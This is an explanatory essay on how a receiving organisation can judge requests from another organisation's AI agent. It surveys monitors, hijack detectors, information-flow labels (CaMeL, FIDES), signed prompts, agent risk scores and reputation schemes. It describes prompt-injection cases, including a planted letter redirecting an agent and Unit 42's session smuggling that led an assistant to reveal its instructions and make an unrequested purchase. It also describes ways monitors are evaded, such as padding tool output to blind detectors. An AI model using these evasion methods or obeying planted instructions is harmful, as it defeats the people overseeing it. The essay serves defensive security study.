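Each time Li and colleagues removed one specialised check, detection fell from 100% to 75%, because the attack that check was meant to catch got through. They take this as evidence that the checks complement one another. It also means that only one specialised check caught each attack, and a fifth attack might not be caught by any. The list of injection phrases is off by default, so an operator who kept the default would have caught three of the four attacks in this simulation. That check works by recognising text, so it has the weakness that profiles were meant to avoid. On the real machine, the attack with the compromised tool also broke the rules on sensitive files and outgoing data.

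The system raised no alerts over 42 harmless actions in six workflows. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. The verifier used only about 0.04% of the processor's time, although the monitor slowed file operations by about a quarter in a test that consisted only of those operations.

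A more serious reason to discount the perfect score is that Li and colleagues wrote the attacks and built the rival defences themselves, and every attack broke at least one of their rules. Nobody who knew the profile tried to do harm within its limits. That should often be possible, since an action the profile permits is not a violation, whoever is behind it. If the agent may read every project its user can read, AEGIS won't report anything when a planted instruction sends the agent to the wrong one. Li and colleagues call this their main limitation and say people should review profiles wherever the stakes are high, including those inferred by a language model.

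Even a careful profile leaves one channel partly open, the encrypted connection to the agent's language model. AEGIS can count the bytes on that connection but can't see what they contain. Alder's agent may copy the transcript into a message to its model as part of its job, so if an attacker can retrieve data from the same channel, AEGIS can't distinguish a malicious copy within the volume limit from a legitimate one.

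### When the receiving system sees only requests

Birch is in a worse position than the operator of a supercomputer, because it can't attach a monitor to the kernel of Alder's machines. Alder could run its own monitor and send Birch signed reports, but Birch would again have to trust the machine that produced them. Without those reports, Birch sees only the series of requests it receives under one name.

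That is enough to expose the straying agent, and perhaps a thief who uses an unfamiliar network address or works through student numbers in order. But if the manipulated agent fetches the right transcript and then copies it elsewhere, the copying happens on a machine that Birch can't see.

An attacker with a stolen key could also ask 50 universities for a few transcripts each, and none of them would see anything unusual. Li and colleagues' two-agent attack was spread out in the same way, and it was visible only in a view of the whole cluster. Universities have no such shared view unless they agree to exchange records.

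Birch's enforcement point holds the request until a decision is made, so Birch can check a fixed limit before the transcript leaves. This gives it one advantage over AEGIS, which has to respond after the kernel has already carried out the action.

Birch might be able to train software to recognise a manipulated agent from its requests, but it can't use detectors that need to look inside the model. One of these is MindGuard, which *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) says detects poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%. MindGuard has to read the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that show which parts of the text influence each word the model produces. The paper proposes a detector that needs only the tool calls and their contents.

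In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined how well detectors of hijacked agents work outside the conditions of their own tests. They used traces, which record the tools an agent called, the inputs it gave them and what they returned. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces, and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs by five commercial models. They measured the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked trace higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

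The detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.999 on AgentDrift but between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, so what they had learned did not carry over. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the best detector on AgentDojo instead, it reached 0.996, but mainly by recognising the benchmark, in which five fixed attack phrases appear in almost every hijacked trace and in no harmless one.

New tools also caused false alarms. One detector, a small neural network that uses the order of tool calls, wrongly flagged 4.5% of unattacked sessions when it had been trained on all the tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names, it wrongly flagged 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

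Several detectors relied on the length of the tools' answers, which an attacker can control by planting text in them. Adding 1,200 characters of padding cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, and another's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the padded instructions would still fool an agent. Even so, this result is the strongest challenge to the view that conduct can't be disguised, because a detector meant to measure conduct may be measuring text that the attacker wrote.

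One monitor that did carry over is AlignmentCheck, released by Meta. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model isn't given the tools' output, which contained the planted text in these tests. AlignmentCheck scored 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, although Meta had tested it there earlier, which may have inflated the score. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of the hijacked runs and 4% of the harmless ones. On AgentDrift, the same judge flagged 31% of the unattacked runs. Where attacks are rare, even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than real ones.

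This supports the idea behind the second view, since comparing actions with the task worked better than learning what past attacks looked like. But AlignmentCheck needs the task and the earlier steps as input, and Birch has neither unless Alder sends them. Abbasi and colleagues also left out every AgentDojo run with fewer than two tool calls, while Birch may have to judge a single call.

### Risk scores in commercial products

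Companies already sell anomaly scoring for agents. Microsoft includes it in Entra, which many organisations use for logins and access tokens. According to documentation from May 2026, Entra learns each agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when it behaves differently. Examples include trying to reach a resource it doesn't usually use, signing in more often than usual, and failing to get into something it has no right to access. Entra also marks an agent as risky if its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft, or if it signs in on behalf of a person whose own account looks compromised. Administrators can also mark an agent as compromised manually.

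Entra combines these findings into a low, medium or high risk level, and a policy can refuse access to agents above a chosen level. Microsoft says Entra checks the policy when it issues or renews a token. An agent that already has a token normally keeps it until the next renewal, although some services can react sooner to certain events. The risk detections are all "offline", meaning that Entra runs them afterwards and doesn't delay the sign-in. An agent that started misbehaving with a new token could therefore finish before Entra detected the risk or rechecked the policy.

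The coverage has other gaps. When an agent acts on a person's behalf, the policies apply to the person, not the agent. An agent that uses an API key bypasses the checks because Entra never issues it a token. Alder's agent, whose certificate comes from an outside issuer, would bypass them too unless Birch moved its transcript service behind Entra. Microsoft notes that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, so an organisation that has set no policy gets no protection.

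For agents with their own identity, the behavioural risk level is the only condition that such a policy can use. Microsoft explains that device health checks, which are common for employees' laptops, don't apply to an agent running as a cloud service, because there is no device to check.

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a score called Dynamic Agent Risk that updates continuously while the agent works. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), the score's inputs include the agent's configuration, the resources it can reach, the potential impact, and signs that its actions are drifting from what its user or organisation intended. The controls run outside the model. Nadim Abdo, the Microsoft vice president responsible for identity, argues in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* that nobody should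 ask a model to be "its own security authority".

How well any of this works is unknown. Neither the documentation nor the coverage of the announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and no independent test of Microsoft's agent scores appears to have been published. Blocking risky agents must sometimes affect legitimate ones, although Microsoft's deployment guidance says it doesn't. A legitimate agent with a new assignment also tries to access unfamiliar resources, and the product has a button for marking false alarms. Elsewhere, Microsoft tells administrators to run a new policy in report-only mode first to see what it would have blocked. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview*, on the security system that the October features extend, advises customers to measure the false-alarm rate themselves.

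Abbasi and colleagues come closest to an independent test of the general method, although they didn't test Microsoft's product. They also audited eleven published evaluations of similar detectors, only one of which included attackers who adapt to the detector. Birch would be wise to treat a high risk score as a reason to look closer, and a low one as fairly weak evidence that the agent isn't compromised.

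### Access in small steps

One objection to the whole view is that Birch can learn how an agent behaves only by letting it act. By the time the agent's conduct is bad enough to notice, it has already had access. If the attacker wanted a transcript, that access may have been enough to get it.

Defenders of the view reply that Birch can use graduated access, which limits the harm from any one mistake. Birch could start by letting Alder's agent ask only whether a named student is enrolled. If those questions match real applications, Birch could release single transcripts, and later up to 50 a day. It could still require a person to approve any change to a record, however long the agent has behaved well. If Birch has 20,000 students and suspends the agent after two requests that match no application, a careless thief gets at most two transcripts of students who never applied.

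Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes Microsoft's announced design, in which agents begin with no standing permissions and receive access task by task, never more than their user has. As an agent's risk score rises, the system takes access away. It can block writing but still allow reading, narrow the data the agent can reach, cut its network connections, require a person's approval, or stop the agent. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses meets suspicious instructions, tries something unrelated to its task, and loses the power to approve expenses but can still review them.

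This suits an expenses system, where the riskiest action is approving a payment. Birch's main risk comes from reading, so it would have to restrict read access first. An agent that had lost only its write access could still leak transcripts.

A good record also proves less about an agent than it would about an employee. A thief who copies the agent's key inherits its record. A single malicious message can also manipulate the agent between one request and the next, so a thousand honest requests mainly show that the agent had not yet read a message that worked. Graduated access is therefore more useful for limiting losses than for finding out which agents to trust.

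Birch could make late detection useful by holding unusual requests overnight, so that the offline checks would have time to finish before the transcript left. Some honest applicants would get a slower answer, but a transfer application can usually wait a day. A payment service that has to respond within seconds couldn't do this.

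## Tracing what the agent has read

On the third view, Birch should find out what Alder's agent has read, because one new document can compromise an agent with a long record of honest requests. A planted instruction has to reach the model as text, so if all the text the model has seen came from Alder's own staff and software, no outsider can have manipulated it through what it read. Each request should therefore carry a provenance label, which records the sources that influenced it.

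The best argument for this view is that nobody has to recognise an attack. The poisoned letter may change neither the approved files nor the request, but a complete record of what the agent read would include it. However the attacker rewords the letter, it still comes from an outsider. Birch can also check a label before it releases anything, whereas a monitor has to wait for the agent to do something odd.

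### How labels combine

The method is called information-flow control. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind it in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents by giving each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), where U means an outsider could have written or altered the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

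When an agent mixes data, the result takes the more cautious label. Writing ⊔ for "combined with", the integrity rules are:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

For confidentiality, only readers on both lists may read the result. Suppose the student, Birch's registrar and Alder's admissions office may read the transcript, while the admissions office and Alder's dean may read the interview notes. Then only the admissions office may read a summary of both.

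These rules are imprecise for language models because it is hard to tell which words in a model's input shaped its answer. The answer therefore takes the combined label of the whole input, so a single U document makes everything the model writes afterwards U.

Two policies then use the labels. A consequential action, such as requesting a transcript or making a payment, may go ahead only if its label is T. Data may go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers. Costa and colleagues point out that the policy on readers doesn't prevent an injection by itself, but limits what the injection can leak.

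### The transcript request with labels

The table follows the label on the model's input through two versions of the same job.

| Step | Agent hasn't read the letter | Agent reads the letter first |
|---|---|---|
| Software loads Alder's system prompt | T | T |
| A staff member asks for applicant 4127's transcript | T ⊔ T = T | T ⊔ T = T |
| Agent opens the recommendation letter | – | T ⊔ U = U |
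| Agent asks Birch for the transcript | T: allowed | U: blocked |

The policy blocks the request on the right even if the letter contains only praise, because the label records what could have influenced the agent, whether or not it did. Alder can avoid some of these refusals by reordering the work. If the agent fetches the transcript before it opens the letter, the request is still T.

The letter could then tell the agent to email the transcript to an outside address. But that address isn't on the transcript's list of readers, so Alder's software blocks the email.

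The labels also have to outlast the session. If the agent saves a note about the letter in March, the note must still be labeled U when the agent loads it in June.

### CaMeL and FIDES

An agent that relies only on labels soon can't do much, because almost any outside document makes its input U. Two designs avoid this by using the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. One model plans the work and uses the tools, while a second, isolated model with no tools reads the untrusted text so that the first doesn't see it.

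CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. Going by the account in Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, it would handle Alder's job roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the staff member's request and writes a plan as program code: open the applicant's file, request the transcript, save it.
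2. Software runs the plan. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software puts it in a variable, a named container that the planner can refer to but can't look inside.
3. If a step needs a fact from the letter, the isolated model extracts it, and the answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels on the call and its inputs with the policy.

The letter can't add a step, because the plan existed before any model read the letter. For the same reason, the planner can't respond to what the agent finds. If Birch replies that it holds the transcript under the student's former name, somebody has to start a new job. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, add that CaMeL takes extra time and tokens and requires developers to restructure their application, though they were proposing a rival framework.

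FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner look at untrusted text but makes it give something up in return:

1. A tool returns the student's file. FIDES shows the planner the fields labelled T and puts each U field in a variable, such as "letter_1".
2. The planner can pass letter_1 to another tool, for instance to save it in the applicant's folder, without reading it.
3. If the planner needs a fact, it puts a question to the isolated model and can fix the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one of 16 partner universities.
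4. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. Its input is then U, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.
5. The policy can treat the inputs of one tool call differently. Alder could insist that the student number be T and still let the covering note contain U text.

Step 3 works because the answer is too short to contain an instruction. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among 16 universities at most four (log₂ 16). The letter's author could still get the agent to pick the wrong university. Step 5 prevents an attack that a behaviour profile would miss, in which the letter's author substitutes the number of another student who really is applying to Alder.

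FIDES tracks data that moves directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent emails an outside referee "file complete" only when the student has passed every course. The email contains none of the transcript, but it reveals that the student passed. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too much ordinary work.

Both designs also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A poisoned tool description would therefore enter the planner's input labelled T. If an agent strays because it misunderstood its task, everything it read would also be labelled T. Kolluri and colleagues state that labels don't protect against a model's own mistakes.

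### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack goal in its environment and used GPT-4o as the model. The completion figures below come from runs without attacks and give the four environments equal weight.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
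|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policies switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The zeros depend partly on how the tests were labelled and scored. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants an attack, but Alder won't know where the attacks are in real documents. They also reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand and set aside attacks that the policies allowed or that changed only the wording of a text. The result is good evidence that the policies work when the labels are right. Someone at Alder still has to assign those labels, and may not think to distrust a letter forwarded by a colleague, for example.

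CaMeL and FIDES greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo, and with GPT-4o, FIDES lowered the completion rate by 34 percentage points. About two-thirds of that drop appears before any policy applies, because GPT-4o was bad at working with variables. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Other tasks fail because they require what the policy is meant to prevent. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

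Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, object to this comparison. An ordinary agent scores 84% only if it may act without asking anyone, while many real agents ask a person to approve each consequential action. They instead counted the tasks that each agent finished without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks this way, FIDES 50%, and their own design, PRUDENTIA, 59%. By this measure, labels increase the number of tasks an agent can finish alone, because it has to ask only when the labels aren't enough to decide whether an action is allowed.

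PRUDENTIA is FIDES with a planner that knows the policies and takes them into account when planning. It can also ask a person to endorse a document, which changes the document's label from U to T. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark and completed 73% of tasks, while FIDES needed about 37 and completed 76%.

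On WASP, a set of 84 attack tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which is easier than the job Alder's agent has because neither task requires reading what strangers have written.

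### A signed chain of instructions

Rajagopalan and Rao's hash chain, which detects unauthorised changes to an agent's history, is half of a larger design. The other half, authenticated prompts, records where each instruction came from. In Alder's case it would work like this:

1. A staff member's instruction becomes the root prompt. Software signs it together with a policy that lists what the agent may and may not use.
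2. When the agent derives a smaller instruction, such as "request transcript 4127 from Birch", the new prompt carries the text and signature of both its parent and the root, along with their restrictions.
3. Each request includes a number that goes up by one every time the agent's history changes, so nobody can resend an old request.
4. The software refuses any prompt that is too many steps from the root. Optionally, a model scores how far the new prompt has drifted from the root's meaning.

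A record like this would be useful to Birch because it could show the original instruction, the request and every step in between, which is much more than a T or a U shows. Neelou and colleagues propose something similar, with a signature on each input and a history of prompts that an auditor can check.

However, the chain records what authorized a request and can miss what influenced it. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the agent signs derived prompts with its own key. If the letter persuades Alder's agent to request a second transcript, the agent signs that request as a descendant of the staff member's instruction. The signatures are genuine, and the letter doesn't appear among the request's ancestors. Only the policy or the optional drift score could stop the request. In FIDES, reading the letter would have changed the label. Rajagopalan and Rao report no AgentDojo results and no figure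 for lost tasks, so their design can't be compared with FIDES on that measure.

### When the label has to reach another organisation

So far, everything has happened inside Alder, whose software attaches the labels, stores them and enforces the policies. Birch receives only a request and a claim that the request's label is T.

Part of the problem is that Alder and Birch may interpret the claim differently. Alder might treat anything a logged-in applicant uploads as trusted, but Birch might not. Costa and colleagues describe a richer integrity label that could help. It lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data merges their lists. A request marked "Alder admissions staff, applicant, letter writer" would let Birch apply its own standard, but it would also tell Birch who wrote the letter.

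The checker also has to establish whether the label's claim is true. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a compromised agent handles the label before it reaches the checker. If the label was unsigned, the agent could change "untrusted" to "trusted" and the checker would accept it. Signing the label prevents this, since an altered label no longer matches its signature. But the agent could still take a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless file and attach it to a request prompted by something else. A check of the signature alone let that request through, because the signature was valid.

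Yocam and colleagues stopped that attack by not letting the agent choose the label. Trusted software between the agents and their tools keeps a ledger of what has entered each agent's input and bases its decisions on it. The system blocked all 24 test attacks, whereas a keyword scanner let 15 through. The test was small, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. Simple unsigned labels also blocked all 24, as long as they stayed within one system. The signatures and the ledger matter only once an agent on the route is compromised.

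The ledger stays at Alder, so Birch would have only the signature to check and would accept the borrowed label, as the signature check did in the test. A likely fix is for Alder's trusted software to sign each outgoing request together with its label, so that the agent never handles the label separately. The signatures also use one secret key for both signing and checking. Birch would need a copy of that key, or the universities could switch to public-key signatures like the one on Alder's certificate. Even then, Birch would be relying on Alder's software not to produce false labels.

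In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated what can happen when one agent acts on another's messages and no label records that it has done so. The group set up a financial assistant that could buy shares and that consulted a separate, malicious research assistant for market news. The two communicated through Agent2Agent, an open protocol for agents that may belong to different organisations. Between receiving a question and answering it, the research assistant sent messages of its own, a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling. In one run, these messages looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. In another, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

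Whoever fills the order sees nothing wrong, because the request comes from the user's own assistant, which has a valid credential and permission to trade. But the decision to buy came from the research assistant. Unit 42 recommends that agents present signed descriptions of themselves, and acknowledges that these stop impostors but not a trusted agent that someone has subverted. It gives no success rate for the attack and hasn't seen it outside its own tests.

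Labels could have stopped the purchase at the financial assistant, where everything the research assistant sent would have been labeled U. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that carries labels from one agent to the next. A label stays until the request meets a written rule for removing it, and a model's explanation of why the request is harmless can't remove it. But if the financial assistant's software doesn't keep labels, the broker has no labels to check.

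Birch faces the same danger if its own records agent talks to Alder's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, assumes by default that any sufficiently capable agent could be compromised, whether one's own or the other party's. Birch's agent should therefore mark whatever Alder's agent tells it as U. The framework also describes a more modest use for labels, tracing the source of a compromise afterwards.

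### When everything is untrusted

The most serious objection is that nearly every useful agent reads untrusted material, so the U label, though accurate, would be almost useless for deciding which requests to admit. Alder's agent, for example, exists to assemble files of letters, forms and essays by people outside Alder. If 98 of every 100 requests reach Birch marked U and one of those 98 is an attack, refusing them all would turn away 97 honest requests.

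Costa and colleagues' results support the objection. When they added labels and policies to an ordinary agent, its completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%. FIDES raised the rate to only 48% by hiding untrusted text in variables.

Another reply is to divide the work among several agents, so that one bad document doesn't affect them all. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this approach by simulating tasks of up to 20 tool calls, spread over 5 to 20 agents, and counting how many calls received the restrictive label. The simulations did not run any language models. Their labels marked sensitive data but combine the same way as T and U.

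Adding agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving all the label-raising tools to a few of them. Direct links between agents also helped, because a message that passes through a third agent leaves its label there. But someone has to monitor the links, and if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Even when each agent could pass data straight to the agent that needed it, labels spread along the steps of the task. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents is enough, and that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

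A person can remove them. In Yocam and colleagues' test, a logged approval that cleared one specific source raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67% to 100%. PRUDENTIA's endorsements serve the same purpose. But an endorsement covers everything in the document, including any text the person can't see. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject the attacks, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work. A member of Alder's staff who endorses 60 letters a day may stop reading them closely.

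*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also suggests ways the labels might be made less crude. They could estimate how much of an untrusted source reached the output, so that a passing influence counts for less than a copied paragraph. The paper also suggests treating signed material from a known author more leniently, but warns that a signature shows where something came from, not whether it is safe. A letter with a verified signature from the student's professor is less likely to contain an attack than an anonymous upload, but someone could have taken over the professor's account.

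Alder can help most by organising the work so that the agent makes important requests early. A transfer applicant could choose their previous university from a fixed menu, and a staff member could confirm the name and student number before the agent opens anything else. The transcript request would then depend on two short fields that a person has checked. If Alder starts a new session for each applicant, one student's letter can't affect the next student's request. Birch could release transcripts automatically when a request arrives with a T that it has reason to believe. It would have to judge other requests in some other way, because a U can result from the agent's normal work and doesn't show that the agent is compromised.

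## Relying on those who vouch for the agent

Birch sees a request and perhaps a label, while Alder can see the letter itself, the log of every tool its agent used, and the member of staff who set the task. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that Birch should leave judging the agent to parties that know it. These could be the agent's operator, a registry of approved agents, a payment network, or universities that have dealt with the agent before. Birch then has the smaller job of choosing reliable parties to vouch for agents and finding out quickly when any of them stops vouching for one.

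Shops already rely on others to vouch for customers. A bookseller who takes a card checks with the card network instead of investigating the customer. The network has records of the card's use elsewhere, and its rules determine who bears the loss from fraud. Similarly, a service that vouches for agents and receives reports from many universities could notice a thief who takes only a few transcripts from each, because it can combine information that each university holds separately.

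Vouching also puts the cost of a mistake on the party best able to prevent it. Birch can't supervise Alder's agent, but it can sign an agreement that makes Alder pay for any harm the agent does, which gives Alder a reason to supervise it properly.

### What each signature proves

Web Bot Auth is a method for checking whose agent is visiting a website. Engineers at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed it, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took it up. Visiting programs otherwise identify themselves mainly through a "user agent", a line of text that any program can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, Alder publishes a public key at a fixed address on its website. For each request, Alder's software signs the name of the site it is contacting, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. Birch fetches the key from Alder's site and verifies the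 signature.

A valid signature proves that the sender could use a key that Alder publishes, and that the sender meant the request for Birch at about that time. A third university that received a signed request couldn't pass it on to Birch, because the signature would be for the wrong recipient. The signature covers only the parts of the request the sender chose to sign, so Birch should insist that the student number is one of them. A valid signature also doesn't show that the operator deserves trust, since anyone can register a domain and publish a key there.

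Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the card company announced in October 2025, adds a voucher to the same technique. Suppose a student's shopping agent is buying a textbook from an online bookshop:

1. Visa reviews the company that operates the agent and lists its public key in a directory.
2. The agent opens the textbook's page. Its signature covers the shop's domain, the address of the page, a creation time, an expiry time a few minutes later, a nonce, and a tag for either browsing or paying.
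3. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, gets the key from Visa's directory and verifies the signature. It rejects the request if the time has run out or the nonce has appeared before.
4. The agent can add a signed object about the student, which lets the shop recognise an existing customer.
5. To buy the book, the agent sends a request with the paying tag and a signed object that holds the payment details. Each object repeats the nonce from its request, so nobody can move it to a different one.
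6. The shop submits the payment, which the student's bank can still decline.

The signature in step 3 proves that an operator accepted by Visa sent this request, for this page, in the last few minutes. Proving that the student wanted the book requires a separate signed document, called a purchase mandate.

Instead of using a card network, universities could each run their own certificate authority, the service that issues certificates, and federate these authorities. Birch stores the public key of Alder's authority, along with a rule that this authority may vouch only for names that belong to Alder. A valid certificate then proves that Alder's authority issued the name to the holder of the key in the certificate. An attacker who takes over Alder's authority can invent any number of Alder agents but no agents from a third university. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, checks of this kind stopped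 every certificate in which an issuer vouched for another organisation.

None of these signatures shows whether the agent has been manipulated. If a hidden instruction in a customer review gets the shopping agent to order three copies, its software signs that order with the same key. The operator would have to notice the manipulation and tell somebody.

### When the voucher changes its mind

Telling other systems that a token should no longer be trusted is hard, because many of them never check with the issuer once the token has been issued. They verify the token's signature themselves, which is fast but means that the token may keep working after its issuer has revoked it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acknowledge in their latest guidelines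 that revoking such tokens across a whole system isn't always possible.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is meant to let one party, the transmitter, tell another, the receiver, about changes affecting users, sessions or devices. The two set up a stream that covers named subjects. When something changes, the transmitter sends a signed message that identifies the issuer, the intended recipient, the subject and the change. It can push the message to the receiver's web address or hold it until the receiver asks for it.

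A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events. These are the ones most relevant to Birch:

| Event | Likely sender | What Birch could do |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | Alder's login system, after an administrator ends the agent's session | End its own session with the agent |
| Credential change | Alder's login system, after it revokes or replaces a key | Refuse the old key |
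| Token claims change | Alder's login system, after it narrows the agent's role | Apply the narrower role to tokens already in use |
| Device compliance change | Software that checks the state of Alder's machines | Hold requests from that machine |
| Risk level change | A service that monitors the agent | Demand a step-up check |

The third column is Birch's choice, because the standards define what a message means but let the receiver decide how to respond. Birch might end a session automatically when Alder revokes it, but ask a staff member to review a rise in risk. Otherwise anyone who got control of Alder's transmitter could shut out honest agents by raising their risk levels. Birch could also send signals to Alder, for example to report that Alder's agent has asked for transcripts of students who never applied.

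The profile has no event for an agent that is following a stranger's instructions. Alder could send a change of risk level and give that as the reason, but only after something at Alder had detected it. Silence from Alder is also hard to interpret, because the framework's test message proves that the stream is working but not that anyone at Alder is watching the agent. A message that arrives even a minute after the transcript has left can protect only later ones.

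Few organisations exchange such signals with outsiders yet. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that when one organisation revokes an agent's credentials, the others it works with have no standard way to find out. Kolhe builds the agent-security business at Okta, which sells login systems, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But Okta acknowledges that its own product for tracing agents' calls covers applications that all use a single login provider, and that tracing calls across organisations is still an open problem.

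### Reputation among earlier counterparts

If no single party knows the agent well enough, Birch could pool the experience of everyone who has dealt with it. The best-known method comes from file sharing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) addressed networks where strangers downloaded files from one another and some files were fake.

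Each member i scores every other member j by subtracting bad dealings from good ones, which gives s(i,j). It then turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, counting negative scores as zero:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0).

Suppose Birch has had 30 more good dealings than bad with Cedar University, and 10 more good than bad with Dogwood University. Birch's trust is then 0.75 in Cedar and 0.25 in Dogwood. Cedar gives 0.6 of its trust to Alder, and Dogwood gives 0.2. Birch's second-hand trust in Alder is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Cedar's opinion counts for more because Birch trusts Cedar more.

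EigenTrust repeats this step across the whole network until every member has one stable score. Writing t for the list of scores, C for the table of shares, and p for a list of founding members that everyone trusts from the start, each round computes

t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p,

where a is the fraction of trust that returns to the founders in every round.

That fraction, a, is a defence against collusion. Suppose some fake universities praise only each other. If a were zero, any trust that reached the ring would stay there. If a is 0.2, the ring keeps 80% of its trust in each round, and after 20 rounds it has about 1% of what it started with. The defence is weaker if honest members also praise the ring. If they pass it 2% of all trust in every round, its score settles at 8%, five times what it would be if the ring's members didn't praise each other. In the original simulations, EigenTrust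 still cut the number of fake files significantly when attackers cooperated.

New identities are harder to deal with. EigenTrust counts negative scores as zero, so a member who cheated everybody has the same score as one who just joined. A cheat therefore loses nothing by rejoining under a new name. Honest newcomers also start with no score, so the original design occasionally sends them requests to let them earn one. Alder can create a new agent in seconds, so Birch would do better to attach the reputation to Alder than to each agent.

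A good record, even a pooled one, can't rule out that somebody manipulated the agent this morning. The score also barely changes once the agent misbehaves. If Alder's agent has 1,000 good dealings with Birch and then leaks a transcript, its score falls to 999, and only if Birch learns of the leak. A person who downloads a fake song can find out by playing it, but Birch can't see a leak that happens at Alder, so it would record another success.

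### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, a thief used the trusted status of a chat agent called Drift to get into many companies' records. Companies put Drift, which is owned by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many had also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, through OAuth, a standard that lets one service into another without sharing a password. Each connection gave Drift an access token and a refresh token, which it could exchange for new access tokens. Drift stored these tokens for all its customers.

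Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its notices, the thief got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, then into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud, and took the tokens from there. The dates and times below also draw on *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the investigators' report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), and on Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims. Times are UTC.

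| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest activity in the intrusion |
| March to June | The thief downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
| 8 August | Theft from customers' Salesforce records begins |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records with Drift's credential |
| 13 to 16 August | The thief lists what is there, reads some support cases, counts the rest and looks up the limits on requests |
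| 17 August, 11:11 | The thief exports the text of the support cases in under three and a half minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 18 August | Last known theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
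| 28 August | Investigators confirm that the thief also stole tokens for Drift's email product |

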